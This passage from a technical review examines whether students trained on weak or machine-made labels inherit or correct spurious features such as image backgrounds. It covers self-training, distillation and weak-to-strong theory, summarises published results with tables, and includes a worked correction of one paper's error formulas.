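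The rule closely resembles labeller B, since it follows one cue and errs exactly where that cue is misleading. On average, the student was right on 95.5% of the negative reviews and the rule on 89.5%. Even if all the student's errors were copied from the rule, it must have corrected at least 57% of the rule's errors. So a pretrained student can correct errors that are completely systematic. A student with no pretrained features, which saw only which words occurred, was exactly as accurate as the rule in both classes.

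These measurements are encouraging but limited. Finding the worst-expanding set exactly is intractable, so Lang and colleagues took the lowest value from five trained students, and the true c could be lower. They also left the inconsistency term out of the computed bounds. Their paraphrases show that reviews with the same sentiment and the opposite cue exist, but the bounds assume that the student treats them alike, which is doubtful when a spurious feature is strong.

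They reported accuracy by class, but not separately for reviews with a misleading cue. They also did not vary how common such reviews were or try a cue that is prominent in the pretrained features. A single word probably influences SentenceBERT's features much less than a background influences an image model's.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the same theory to a network that outlines overlapping cell nuclei in microscope images of the brain. The network's observed error was 0.17, lower than its supervisor's. The computed upper bound was 0.32, so the bound held, but it was nearly twice the observed error and therefore only a rough guide.

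### Overlap density

Expansion is hard to measure and even harder to change. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a more practical quantity called overlap density. It is the share of examples in the data that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor and the student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels these overlap examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the correct labels. The student can then apply the hard pattern to examples that contain only that pattern, where the supervisor is unreliable.

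Their theorem adapts the one by Lang and colleagues. It assumes expansion between correctly labelled overlap examples and wrongly labelled examples with only the hard pattern, and it bounds the student's error on those wrongly labelled examples.

Real examples are not marked with their patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate them. They first classify the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. They then classify as overlap the remaining examples whose features align most closely with those of the hard-only examples.

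They then varied the share of overlap examples in the training data. In one set of experiments, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on 19 language datasets. In another, a combination of hand-written rules supervised a small network on nine datasets. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples. It could fall below the supervisor's when there were too few, and approach that of a student trained on correct labels when there were many. In a simulation where the patterns were known, most of the gain was on the hard-only examples.

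In the bird example, the background is the easy pattern and the bird is the hard one. Every majority photograph contains both, so B's training data have an overlap density of 90% and should be excellent by that measure. But the student can label these photographs correctly from either the background or the bird, so the correct labels teach it about the bird only if it doesn't rely on the background alone.

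The scheme also has no category for the minority photographs. A hard-only example, such as a duck against a blank wall, lacks the easy pattern, so its label is close to a guess. A duck on land has an easy pattern that indicates the wrong class, so its wrong label is predictable from the background. A supervisor that relies on background would also be as confident about a duck on land as about a duck on water, so a method that looks for low confidence would miss the error. Shin and colleagues did not test data with a misleading easy pattern or measure accuracy on a minority group. Their results therefore show that majority labels can help where the supervisor has no cue, but they don't show whether those labels help where the cue is misleading.

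## Does training on a model's own labels weaken or strengthen a spurious feature?

Engineers trained models on machine-made labels long before anyone studied weak-to-strong generalization. Two common methods are self-training and distillation, in which a student trains on the outputs of a teacher that is usually larger and more accurate. Both differ somewhat from weak-to-strong training, but they show how training on a model's labels can affect a spurious feature or a small group. The results are mixed, with training weakening the spurious feature in some cases and strengthening it in others.

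### How self-training can remove a spurious feature

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell ducks from sparrows in photographs where ducks were nearly always on water and sparrows on land. It relies mostly on the bird and a little on the background. It then labels new photographs, in which each species appears on water half the time, and trains on those labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that such training can remove the reliance on the background, even without correct labels for the new photographs or any indication of which feature is spurious.

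Their proof covers a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier gives each example a score, the sum of a core part and a spurious part. The sign of the score determines the label, and its distance from zero measures confidence. Training lowers the average of

exp(−|score|),

so it makes the classifier more confident in whatever labels it currently gives. The scores cannot all simply grow, because the algorithm rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step.

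A simplified example shows how this can work against the background. Suppose the bird contributes μ to the score, and the background adds s in half of the photographs and subtracts s in the other half. If μ is larger than s, the background never changes the label, and the average loss is

½ [exp(−μ − s) + exp(−μ + s)].

The average loss grows with s because an opposing background raises the loss by more than a supporting one lowers it. With μ = 3, the average loss is 0.050 at s = 0 and 0.077 at s = 1. Training therefore reduces s.

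If μ is positive but smaller than s, the background determines the label. The average loss is then ½ [exp(−s − μ) + exp(−s + μ)], which falls as s grows, so training on these photographs increases the weight on the background. Whether that weight shrinks overall depends on whether the other photographs reduce it by more than these increase it.

The theorem by Chen and colleagues guarantees that it fades under these conditions:

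- In the new data, the spurious features follow a normal distribution and are independent of both the label and the core features.
- The core features form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The first classifier has a low average loss on the new data, and its weights on the core features make up at least half the length of its whole weight vector.
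- The spurious part of its score varies little. They give 0.03 as a workable limit on the variance, and some distributions need a lower one.

The weight on the spurious features then falls below any chosen ε in a number of steps that grows only as log(1/ε), although the number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴. The general theorem does not bound the final accuracy. In a simpler case, where the single core feature is normally distributed within each class, the classifier converges to the most accurate one possible.

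Chen and colleagues also tested neural networks on two tasks. One was recognising handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious feature, and the other was telling men from women in CelebA portraits, with hair colour as the spurious feature. The table shows accuracy on new data, in per cent.

| Task | Labelled images with colour tied to the label | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
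| Ten digits | 95% | 82 | 91 |
| Ten digits | 97% | 72 | 67 |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 80% | 94 | 96 |
| Men against women | 100% | 81 | 88 |

To check the mechanism on the two-class digits, they recoloured each test image 1,000 times. For 9,251 of the 10,000 images, self-training moved the average score further from zero without changing its sign and made the scores vary less with colour, as the theory predicts.

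The portrait experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions. The labelled set contained only blond men and non-blond women, while the 57,000 new portraits kept CelebA's natural pattern, in which about 94% of blond people are women. Hair colour was therefore still correlated with gender in the new data, but in the opposite direction. The network also continued to train on the labelled portraits. The result shows that self-training can help when a correlation changes, but it doesn't test the independence condition.

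### When the same training strengthens the feature

Chen and colleagues describe two cases in which self-training strengthens the spurious feature. In one, the classifier ignores the core feature, so μ is zero for every photograph. The loss is then exp(−s), which falls as s grows. Training therefore makes the classifier more confident in predictions based on the background and doesn't teach it to use the bird.

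A classifier that is accurate from the start can fail too. Suppose μ is 10 in 99% of the photographs, and in the other 1% the bird is so unclear that μ is zero. With s = 1, the classifier is about 99.5% accurate and its average loss is below 0.004. A small increase in s raises the loss on each clear photograph at a rate of about 0.00005 and lowers it on each unclear one at a rate of 0.37. The unclear photographs' combined effect on the average loss is about 70 times as large, even though the clear ones are 99 times as numerous, so reliance on the background grows.

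The majority labels in this example are correct, but the classifier is already so confident in them that dropping the background would barely lower the training loss. This obstacle differs from a lack of expansion, where the correctly labelled examples are not similar enough to the others. If μ were 3 for the clear photographs, they would influence the background's weight about 16 times as strongly as the unclear ones, and that weight would shrink. Confident labels help most when the classifier can still become somewhat more confident, which is why the theorem rules out extremely narrow, isolated clusters.

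In the experiment with ten digits, a small change reversed the outcome. When Chen and colleagues tied colour to the digit in 97% of the labelled images instead of 95%, self-training lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The first network was still right on 72% of the new images. A random colour matches the digit only about one time in ten, so the network must have been right on at least 69% of the mismatched images. Accuracy above one half on mismatched images was therefore not enough for self-training to help, as expected when a model's errors depend on a feature it can detect.

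*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a similar failure with photographs. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled test data, often by making its predictions more confident. On Waterbirds, such methods lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the unadapted model. This happened even though the test images break the correlation between bird and background by showing each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds.

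Choosing only confident predictions did not solve the problem either. Within the worst group, the most confident quarter of the predictions was the least accurate. Heat maps suggested that the confident correct predictions depended mainly on the bird, and the confident wrong ones more on the background. The same paper proposes a method that distorts the object in each image and trains only on images where this makes the predicted label much less probable. The method raised worst-group accuracy above the unadapted model's, which supports the view that labels that depend on the background are the harmful ones, however confident the model is.

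### Groups that start ahead tend to gain more

Semi-supervised learning combines a small set of correct labels with many examples that the model labels itself. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) measured how much different groups gain from it with a "benefit ratio", which is PGR for one group at a time, with the starting model in place of the weak supervisor. A negative ratio means the group lost accuracy.

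Their theory covers a model that trains on the labelled examples and then labels the rest once for a second model. Let N be the total number of examples, N_U the number without correct labels, and η the first model's error rate in a group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second model's error in that group is at most

η · N_U/N + √(2 ln(4/δ)/N) + a term for ambiguous labels.

More examples reduce the square-root term but do not change the first term. A group can lose accuracy when the harm from its wrong labels exceeds the benefit of more examples. Zhu and colleagues argue that the bound is tight for a model that learns to reproduce its labels, so it does not describe one that corrects them. They also regard labelling once as a worst case, because most practical methods relabel the data repeatedly.

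In the experiments on images and text, groups with higher starting accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even when all groups were the same size. Chance variation in starting accuracy does not explain this, since overestimating a group's starting accuracy lowers its benefit ratio. In a CIFAR-10 run where some classes had 25 labelled images and others had 12, accuracy rose for cars but fell below its starting level for dogs.

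Zhu and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments. They divided the comments into eight groups by which of four racial identities a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic.

| Labelled comments and balancing | Range of benefit ratios | Standard deviation | Groups that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, no balancing | −14% to 29% | 19.3 | 3 of 8 |
| 400, labelled data balanced | −11% to 34% | 17.3 | 2 of 8 |
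| 400, all data balanced | −7% to 41% | 15.3 | 1 of 8 |
| 800, all data balanced | 4% to 25% | 7.6 | none |

The trend towards equality is clear, but the results for individual groups are unstable. The ratio for non-toxic comments that mention white people fell from 29% to −7% as the balancing increased. These experiments also do not isolate a spurious feature. Dogs in CIFAR-10 may just be hard to recognise, with no misleading background involved. The study shows that an early disadvantage can persist or grow, whatever caused it.

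### What a student takes from a stronger teacher

In distillation, the teacher usually gives a probability for every class instead of a single label. The student trains on these probabilities, often mixed with the dataset's correct labels. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared students trained this way with identical networks trained on the correct labels alone. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a student with the same design as its teacher had 0.4 points higher average accuracy than the network trained without a teacher, but 2.6 points lower accuracy on the ten worst classes.

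They found a similar pattern in census records, where the task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had very few training images, then sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. Distillation lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. Reducing the teacher's influence on the classes it often got wrong raised that accuracy to 4.2%, which is good evidence that the teacher's errors had caused much of the loss.

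But distillation does not always hurt small groups. It raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points in a version of CIFAR-10 with some rare classes, and by 3.3 points in the ordinary CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to learn some rare classes well from a few images, in which case a teacher's labels can help with those classes too.

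Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, studied spurious features directly, rather than differences between classes. They trained large teachers with group DRO, so that the teachers did well in every group, and then distilled them into smaller students on the original training data, where the spurious feature was still correlated with the label. The datasets included CivilComments, where mentioning a demographic group is a spurious sign of toxicity, and MultiNLI, where negation words are a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

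| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, dataset's labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, equal mix of both | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher's outputs only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |

Distillation weakened the spurious feature compared with training on the dataset's labels, but not compared with the teacher. Every student did worse than its teacher in the worst group, but students trained only on the teacher's outputs did far better there than those trained only on the dataset's labels. Machine-made labels can therefore be better for a minority group than the original ones when the teacher is accurate on that group. The comparison does not show why, but the benefit may come partly from using probabilities, which carry more information than single labels.

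Lee and Lee also observed that the student's worst group tended to be the teacher's worst group, even when another group had fewer training images. This was clearest for students that reused the teacher's last layer and learned to match its internal features. On Waterbirds, one such student was 71.4% accurate in the teacher's worst group, which had 184 training images, and 84.6% accurate in the smallest group, which had 56. The teacher's accuracies in these two groups were 90.8% and 91.0%, and a difference of 0.2 points can hardly explain the student's difference of 13. On CelebA, the teacher's worst group was also the smallest, so we can't tell whether the student did worst there because of the teacher's weakness or the group's size. The match is therefore weak evidence that students inherit a teacher's weaknesses.

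A student can learn a spurious feature even when its teacher hardly uses it. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled image networks into smaller ones that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some training images, with a different digit for each kind of bird. The digits in the test images were random. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of students trained on the teacher's outputs, by the share of images with a digit. Guessing would score 20%.

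| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | No digits | Digits on half | Digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97–98 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNet | 98 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| Vision transformer, EfficientFormer | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

The teachers were almost always right despite the digits, so wrong labels cannot explain the students' failure. With a digit on every training image, reading the digit gave nearly the same answers as recognising the bird, and most students learned to read the digit. The losses in accuracy were large even when half of the test images had no digit. If the MobileNet student was still 90% accurate on the test images without digits, it was right on only about 35% of the images with digits.

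Chormai and colleagues also trained some students to match the teacher's internal activations, which limits the ways a student can reach the same output. Three older methods of this kind helped little with the two larger teachers. A newer one, which matches the parts of the activations most relevant to the task, raised the scores in the last column to 86.4, 66.9 and 58.3. The experimenters chose the settings for every method using correctly labelled images with random digits, so these results may be better than they would be without such images.

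*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering four families of language and image models and several training methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. It reports the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on examples where the spurious feature is misleading. This gap was usually larger for students than for their teachers. A bigger teacher did not reliably help. With the smallest student and standard training, one increase in teacher size widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Abilities transferred better when the teacher and student were similar in size.

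The accuracy gap between ordinary and hard examples can widen without more errors on the hard ones. When Cheng and colleagues compared distilled students with models of the same size trained without a teacher, distillation mainly raised accuracy on the ordinary data and left accuracy on the hard examples almost unchanged. Some students were also right on hard examples that their teachers got wrong. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* that students can surpass their teachers on the worst class if the training objective gives that class extra weight.

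### Which conditions decide the direction?

The earlier count of exceptions explains much of the disagreement. For N photographs, with a minority share of m and an error rate of e on that minority, the species rule has N · m · (1 − 2e) fewer exceptions than the background rule. Breaking the correlation in the new data raises m, which increases the advantage of whichever rule already has fewer exceptions. For 10,000 photographs with e = 30%, raising m from 10% to 50% increases the species rule's advantage from 400 exceptions to 2,000. With e = 70%, the background rule has the advantage, which grows by the same amount.

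Diverse unlabelled data are therefore most useful when the first model is already fairly accurate on the minority. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding in weak-to-strong training that more minority examples in the unlabelled data increased students' gains when the supervisor had not learned the spurious correlation, but reduced them when it had. The count is only a rough guide, though, because self-training can do harm on the coloured digits even when e is well below one half.

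If the correlation persists, m is small and even perfect labels may not be enough. In the wading-bird experiment with a digit on every image, m was zero, so almost nothing in the labels favored the bird over the digit. Lee and Lee provide some evidence that other data can help. When they trained the student to match a Waterbirds teacher's features on ImageNet photographs instead of the correlated training images, the student's worst-group accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.1%. On CelebA, the same change lowered it from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because ImageNet is a poor substitute for portraits. ImageNet is also much larger than Waterbirds, which may explain part of the improvement on Waterbirds.

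The effect also depends on how often the labels change. Chen and colleagues analysed a method that relabels the data after every training step, so a small reduction in the background's influence improves the next labels, which can reduce that influence further. With fixed labels, a student that eventually fits all of them copies the first model, including its reliance on the background. On the ten digits with 95% correlation, accuracy also rose when Chen and colleagues relabelled the data only 3, 6 or 30 times, but relabelling at every step gave better accuracy in the same training time.

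Refreshing the labels can also compound errors. The network that fell from 72% to 67% relabelled its data at every step too. Standard weak-to-strong training keeps the supervisor's labels fixed, which prevents both this compounding and the gradual improvement. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used combines the two approaches, adding the student's own changing answers to the fixed labels.

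The student in weak-to-strong training also differs from the students in these settings. In the self-training experiments, the second model starts as a copy of the first and has already learned to use the spurious feature. In distillation, the student is often too small to learn everything its teacher can distinguish. A strong pretrained student has neither limitation, and its own features may make the bird easier to recognise than its supervisor's features do.

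## What happens in weak-to-strong training when the data contain a spurious feature?

A strong student may find the bird easy to recognise, but the supervisor that labels its training data may have seen few minority photographs. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Liu and colleagues derived formulas for both models' errors in this situation, then ran experiments with pretrained image models and different shares of minority examples. In the formulas, and for most of the models they tried, the student improved less on its supervisor as the gap between the minority shares in their training data grew.

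### The model

Let ℓ be the minority's share of the labelled data used to train the supervisor, u its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test data. Then t is ½ for a balanced test, 0 for a test on the majority alone, and 1 for a test on the minority alone. The supervisor often exists already, so practitioners can usually choose only u.

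Each example has two sets of features. The core features are a long list of d numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights in both groups. Each training label is that output plus random noise of variance σ². The group features are a short list of numbers that average zero in the majority group and a nonzero value in the minority group, and they vary randomly around these averages. In the bird example, the core features describe the bird, and the group features indicate whether the background is unusual for that bird.

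Unlike a spurious feature in the usual sense, these group features don't help predict the label. A water background suggests a duck, but knowing only that a background is unusual doesn't help identify the species. In this theory, a model therefore gains nothing by using the group features as a shortcut, and "spurious correlation" means only that one group is larger than the other.

Both models are linear models on fixed pretrained features. Each computes a few numbers, its group readings, from the group features. Its inputs are the core features and the product of every core feature with every group reading. The products let a model give a duck's beak one weight on usual backgrounds and another on unusual ones. The correct weights are the same on both, but a model has to learn that from its data. With d core features and p − 1 group readings, a model has p · d weights to learn.

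The supervisor has at least as many group readings as the student, so its features mix the bird with the background more heavily. Liu and colleagues justify this with the example of cows and camels. A strong model that has learned where each animal lives can encode "typical background" in a few numbers, while a weaker model needs a less compact description. Both models can represent the correct rule exactly by giving every product a weight of zero.

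### How random noise turns into group-dependent error

The supervisor fits its labelled examples by least squares, and the random noise in their labels slightly distorts all its weights. A distorted weight on a product changes the output by an amount that depends on the group reading, so the supervisor errs differently on the two groups even though the noise was unrelated to group. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same distortions affect every photograph the supervisor labels for the student.

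The minority tends to fare worse for the same reason that a straight line fitted to noisy points is less reliable far from their average. A small error in the line's slope changes its predictions more there. If the minority makes up 5% of the labelled data, the average group reading is close to the majority's and far from the minority's.

Random errors in the original labels can become systematic errors in the weak model's labels, because the weak model fits some of the noise it was trained on. The student could average out the noise if it saw the original labels, but it sees only the weak model's outputs.

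### The two error formulas

Let n be the number of labelled examples and D the squared distance between the two groups' average readings in the supervisor, divided by the variance of the scatter. Liu and colleagues derived the expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, when d, n and the number of weak labels are all large. For the supervisor it is

σ²(d/n) · [p + (t − ℓ)²D].

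The factor in front is the error from estimating d weights from n noisy labels. Liu and colleagues attribute the first term in the brackets, p, to label noise alone. The supervisor would have this error even if the test data had the same minority share as its training data. They attribute the second term to the spurious correlation, and it grows with the square of the difference between those shares. Both contributions to the error vanish if the training labels contain no noise, because σ² multiplies both terms.

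The student's error is

σ²(d/n) · [q + ‖(u − ℓ)μ + (t − u)Ξμ′‖²/τ² + a small term].

Here μ is the difference between the groups' average readings in the supervisor, μ′ is the same difference in the student, and τ² is the variance of the scatter, so D = ‖μ‖²/τ². The matrix Ξ measures how much the two models' readings overlap, and q is 1 plus the sum of the squared entries of Ξ. If the readings don't overlap, Ξ is zero and q is 1. The small term is proportional to d/N, where N is the number of weak labels, so it shrinks as N grows.

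With no overlap and plenty of weak labels, only

1 + (u − ℓ)²D

remains in the brackets. Such a student cannot represent the supervisor's group-dependent distortions, so it filters them out, as in the earlier split between inherited and filtered error. But it still fits their average over its own data. That average is smallest when u = ℓ, for the same reason that a fitted line is most reliable at the centre of its points. When u differs from ℓ, the student absorbs a larger average distortion into its weights on the core features and applies it to both groups. That is why t no longer appears.

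When the two models' readings overlap, the student can reproduce some of the distortions, and its gain shrinks. The best u can then differ from ℓ. In one set of simulations with ℓ = 0.1, Liu and colleagues made the groups easier to tell apart in the student's readings, and the best u rose from 0.10 to 0.34.

### A worked example and a mistake in the proof

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test. Let p be 3 and D be 30, with no overlap between the readings and unlimited weak labels. In units of σ²d/n, the published formulas give

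supervisor: 3 + (0.5 − 0.4)² × 30 = 3.3

student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)² × 30 = 3.7.

The student is worse than its supervisor by these formulas, and more weak labels would not help. The student's error would fall to 1.0 if the minority also made up 40% of its data. Liu and colleagues state that, for the first set of shares, the student fails whenever D exceeds 12.5(p − 1), which is 25 here.

However, the figures are inconsistent with a population made of two groups. The same formula gives the supervisor an error of 7.8 on the majority and 13.8 on the minority. A balanced test draws equally on both groups, so the supervisor's error on it must be the average, 10.8, not 3.3.

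The proof miscalculates the average squared group reading. If 40% of examples have a reading of 1 and the rest have 0, the average square is 0.4, but the proof uses 0.4², or 0.16. The published formulas therefore describe a single cluster of examples whose centre moves as the minority share changes. Two separate groups are more spread out than one cluster, which makes it easier for the supervisor to estimate how the group affects the output.

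Redoing the calculation with the correct average gives, for a student whose readings don't reveal the group,

supervisor: p + (t − ℓ)(1 − 2ℓ)K

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²K

where K = D/(1 + ℓ(1 − ℓ)D). The table compares the two versions on a balanced test, again with p = 3 and D = 30.

| Minority share for supervisor, student | Published: supervisor | Published: student | Corrected: supervisor | Corrected: student |
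|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 40%, 40% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5%, 5% | 9.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 5%, 50% | 9.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

After the correction, the student still does best when its minority share matches the supervisor's, and balanced data still reduce its gain over a supervisor trained on few minority examples. But the student in the first row now clearly improves on its supervisor. Under the corrected formulas, a student of this kind never does worse than its supervisor on a balanced test, for any ℓ and u up to one half.

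The student can still do worse than the supervisor within one group. In the last row, its corrected error is higher than the supervisor's on the majority (3.5 against 2.4) but much lower on the minority (3.5 against 13.6).

Liu and colleagues' formulas also imply that the student's error is equal across the groups, however few minority examples the supervisor saw, if the readings don't overlap and the student has either balanced data or unlimited weak labels. Equal errors aren't necessarily low. In the published example, the student's error is 3.7 on both groups. Under the corrected calculation, this result also requires that the student's readings don't reveal the group. If they reveal it perfectly, the student in the first row has an error of about 1.6 on the majority and 2.3 on the minority, because it can learn a separate distortion for each.

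The simulations match the published formulas closely. Data drawn from two separate groups should not match them, which suggests that the simulated examples also came from a single shifting distribution. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about minority groups, and the experiments on photographs matter more.

### Experiments on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 and MAE. In each of the ten possible pairs, the more accurate model was the student. The researchers froze the pretrained features and trained only a final classification layer, which keeps the experiments close to the theory.

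The four datasets were Waterbirds, BFFHQ, BG-COCO and ImageNet-9. In BFFHQ, a dataset of faces, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. In BG-COCO, which Liu and colleagues built, cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object and comes in two versions, one with each object on a background from another image of the same class and one with a random background. Liu and colleagues report only average accuracy for ImageNet-9 because it has no clearly defined worst group.

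The experiments used two kinds of supervisor, a balanced one trained on equal shares of majority and minority examples and a biased one trained on data with the dataset's original minority share, between 0% and 5%. For each kind, the experiments varied the minority share in the student's data while keeping the number of weak labels constant. All the test sets were balanced.

On average, students outperformed a biased supervisor when their data had the same small share of minority examples. Adding minority examples usually increased the gain over a balanced supervisor but reduced the gain over a biased one. The table shows how many of the ten pairs followed each pattern, for both average and worst-group accuracy.

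| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose with more minority data | Biased supervisor: gain fell with more minority data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10, 9 | 8, 7 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9, 10 | 8, 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7, – | 9, – |

The second pattern is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. For a given supervisor and test set, a smaller gain means a less accurate student. So for most pairs, replacing majority photographs with minority ones lowered the student's accuracy, even on the worst group.

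The pattern is fairly consistent, but in 8 of the 30 worst-group comparisons with a biased supervisor, the gain did not fall. The effects are also modest. Liu and colleagues plot the average results on axes that run from about −4 to +6 percentage points for average accuracy and from about −10 to +10 for worst-group accuracy. Some individual measurements are noisy. Each group in the BFFHQ test set has only 198 faces, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

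### Why might balanced data make the student worse?

The theory attributes the fall to the mismatch between ℓ and u. A simpler explanation is that a biased supervisor mislabels a larger share of the minority, so adding minority photographs lowers the share of correct labels. Suppose the supervisor labels 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority correctly. Then about 93% of the labels are correct when the minority makes up 5% of the student's data, but only 77.5% are when it makes up half.

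Fewer than half of the minority's labels are wrong in this example. A student can still copy errors that fall on particular kinds of photographs, as with the small birds earlier. More examples of each kind make those errors easier to learn.

The earlier case of labeller B and a student that can represent only the bird shows how balancing can even destroy useful information. With +1 and −1 for the two species, this student learns to output the correct species multiplied by

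1 − 2u.

That factor is 0.9 when the minority share is 5%, 0.2 at 40%, and zero at 50%, where the labels therefore contain no information about the bird. The student can learn about the species only through the same correlation that misled the supervisor.

The experiments can't separate these explanations. The theory predicts that the gain peaks where u equals ℓ, but the supervisors' minority shares were either one half or close to zero. Both values are at or near an end of the range that Liu and colleagues tested, so any steady rise or fall would fit the prediction. A supervisor trained with a 20% minority would test this better. If the mismatch matters, the gain should rise until the student's share reaches about 20% and then fall.

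### An improvement on the supervisor is only a partial correction

These experiments show that group-dependent errors do not always remain after averaging. A student with suitable features can do better than a biased supervisor without any ground-truth labels, even when its own data contain few minority examples. Similarly, in the film reviews, a pretrained student corrected more than half of a rule's systematic errors on negative reviews.

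A student can improve on its supervisor and still get most of the minority group wrong. If the supervisor is right on 40% of that group and the student on 45%, the student has gained 5 points but is still wrong on 55%. Liu and colleagues measured the gain over the supervisor, not PGR, so their results do not show how close the students came to the accuracy they would have reached with correct labels.

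Liu and colleagues' plots for individual pairs suggest that much error remained. They chose one pair for each dataset, with a biased supervisor and balanced data for the student. The plots show worst-group accuracy on scales of roughly 50 to 90% for BG-COCO, 40 to 80% for Waterbirds and 30 to 60% for BFFHQ. These ranges include results from an extra round of training that they designed to help the student.

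Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that plain weak-to-strong training often left students worse than their supervisors when the data distribution changed. The gains on these four datasets therefore do not carry over to every change in the data. A change in the minority's share is only one kind of distribution shift, though, and may not cause such failures by itself.

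### Supervisors that cannot see the bird

The slides *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lei, one of the theory's three authors, give two reasons why a student may do better than its supervisor. The student may have information that the supervisor lacks, or it may use the same information more efficiently during fine-tuning. The theory covers only the second reason. In it, both models can represent the correct rule, and all of the supervisor's error comes from training on too few labels, which are noisy. With unlimited labelled data, the supervisor would be perfect, whatever the minority group's share of that data.

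The theory therefore doesn't apply to a supervisor whose features omit the bird. More labelled photographs would not fix that supervisor's errors, and a student that can see the background could reproduce them exactly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) addresses this case for linear regression with many features, dividing the student's error into error passed on by the supervisor, error from fitting the supervisor's labels, and error caused by the supervisor's "blind spots". The last part limits how good the student can become. To match the labels, the student has to give up information it could otherwise have learned. The analysis also shows how a student can suppress the supervisor's random variation, so it supports the distinction between noise that a student filters out and a structural defect that it inherits.

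*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) reports similar results for supervisors with a built-in bias, such as a very small neural network or a model with too large a penalty on its weights. Students that fitted these supervisors' outputs tended to inherit the bias. The analysis also covers cases where the supervisor's and student's inputs are distributed differently. The evidence about spurious features is indirect because the bias comes from a limited model, as with the random-feature models in the earlier section, and not from a misleading background.

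### Can a student have too many weak labels?

In the theory of Liu and colleagues, more weak labels always reduce the student's error, because the student's features filter out errors in the labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a similar pair of regressions in which both models have the same features. There, the student does better than its supervisor only with an intermediate number of weak labels. It learns too little about the task if there are fewer, and reproduces the supervisor's noise if there are more.

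The two results are compatible. If the student's group readings are identical to the supervisor's, q equals p in the formula above, and a student with unlimited weak labels has the same error as its supervisor. A shortage of labels can then filter out the supervisor's errors, as different features otherwise would. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more random features than its supervisor, the filtering depended on whichever was scarcer, the weak labels or the student's features. If a student's features can represent the supervisor's group-dependent errors, collecting more weak labels may therefore make those errors harder to avoid.

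### Students whose features change

Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed in both the theory and the experiments, but full fine-tuning changes them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student whose features change. Training on weak labels strengthens the pretrained feature relevant to the target task, and stopping early preserves the features the student had learned for other tasks. This could help with a spurious feature if the weak labels draw out the student's knowledge of birds.

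But the theorem concerns one target task among several separate ones, while the bird and the background are two features that both help to fit the same labels. If a biased supervisor's labels follow the background more closely than the bird, the same kind of training could strengthen the background feature instead. A student whose initial features favour the bird might then lose some of that advantage during fine-tuning. Experiments with frozen features can't show whether this happens.

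## Which remedies work, and what do they need to know?

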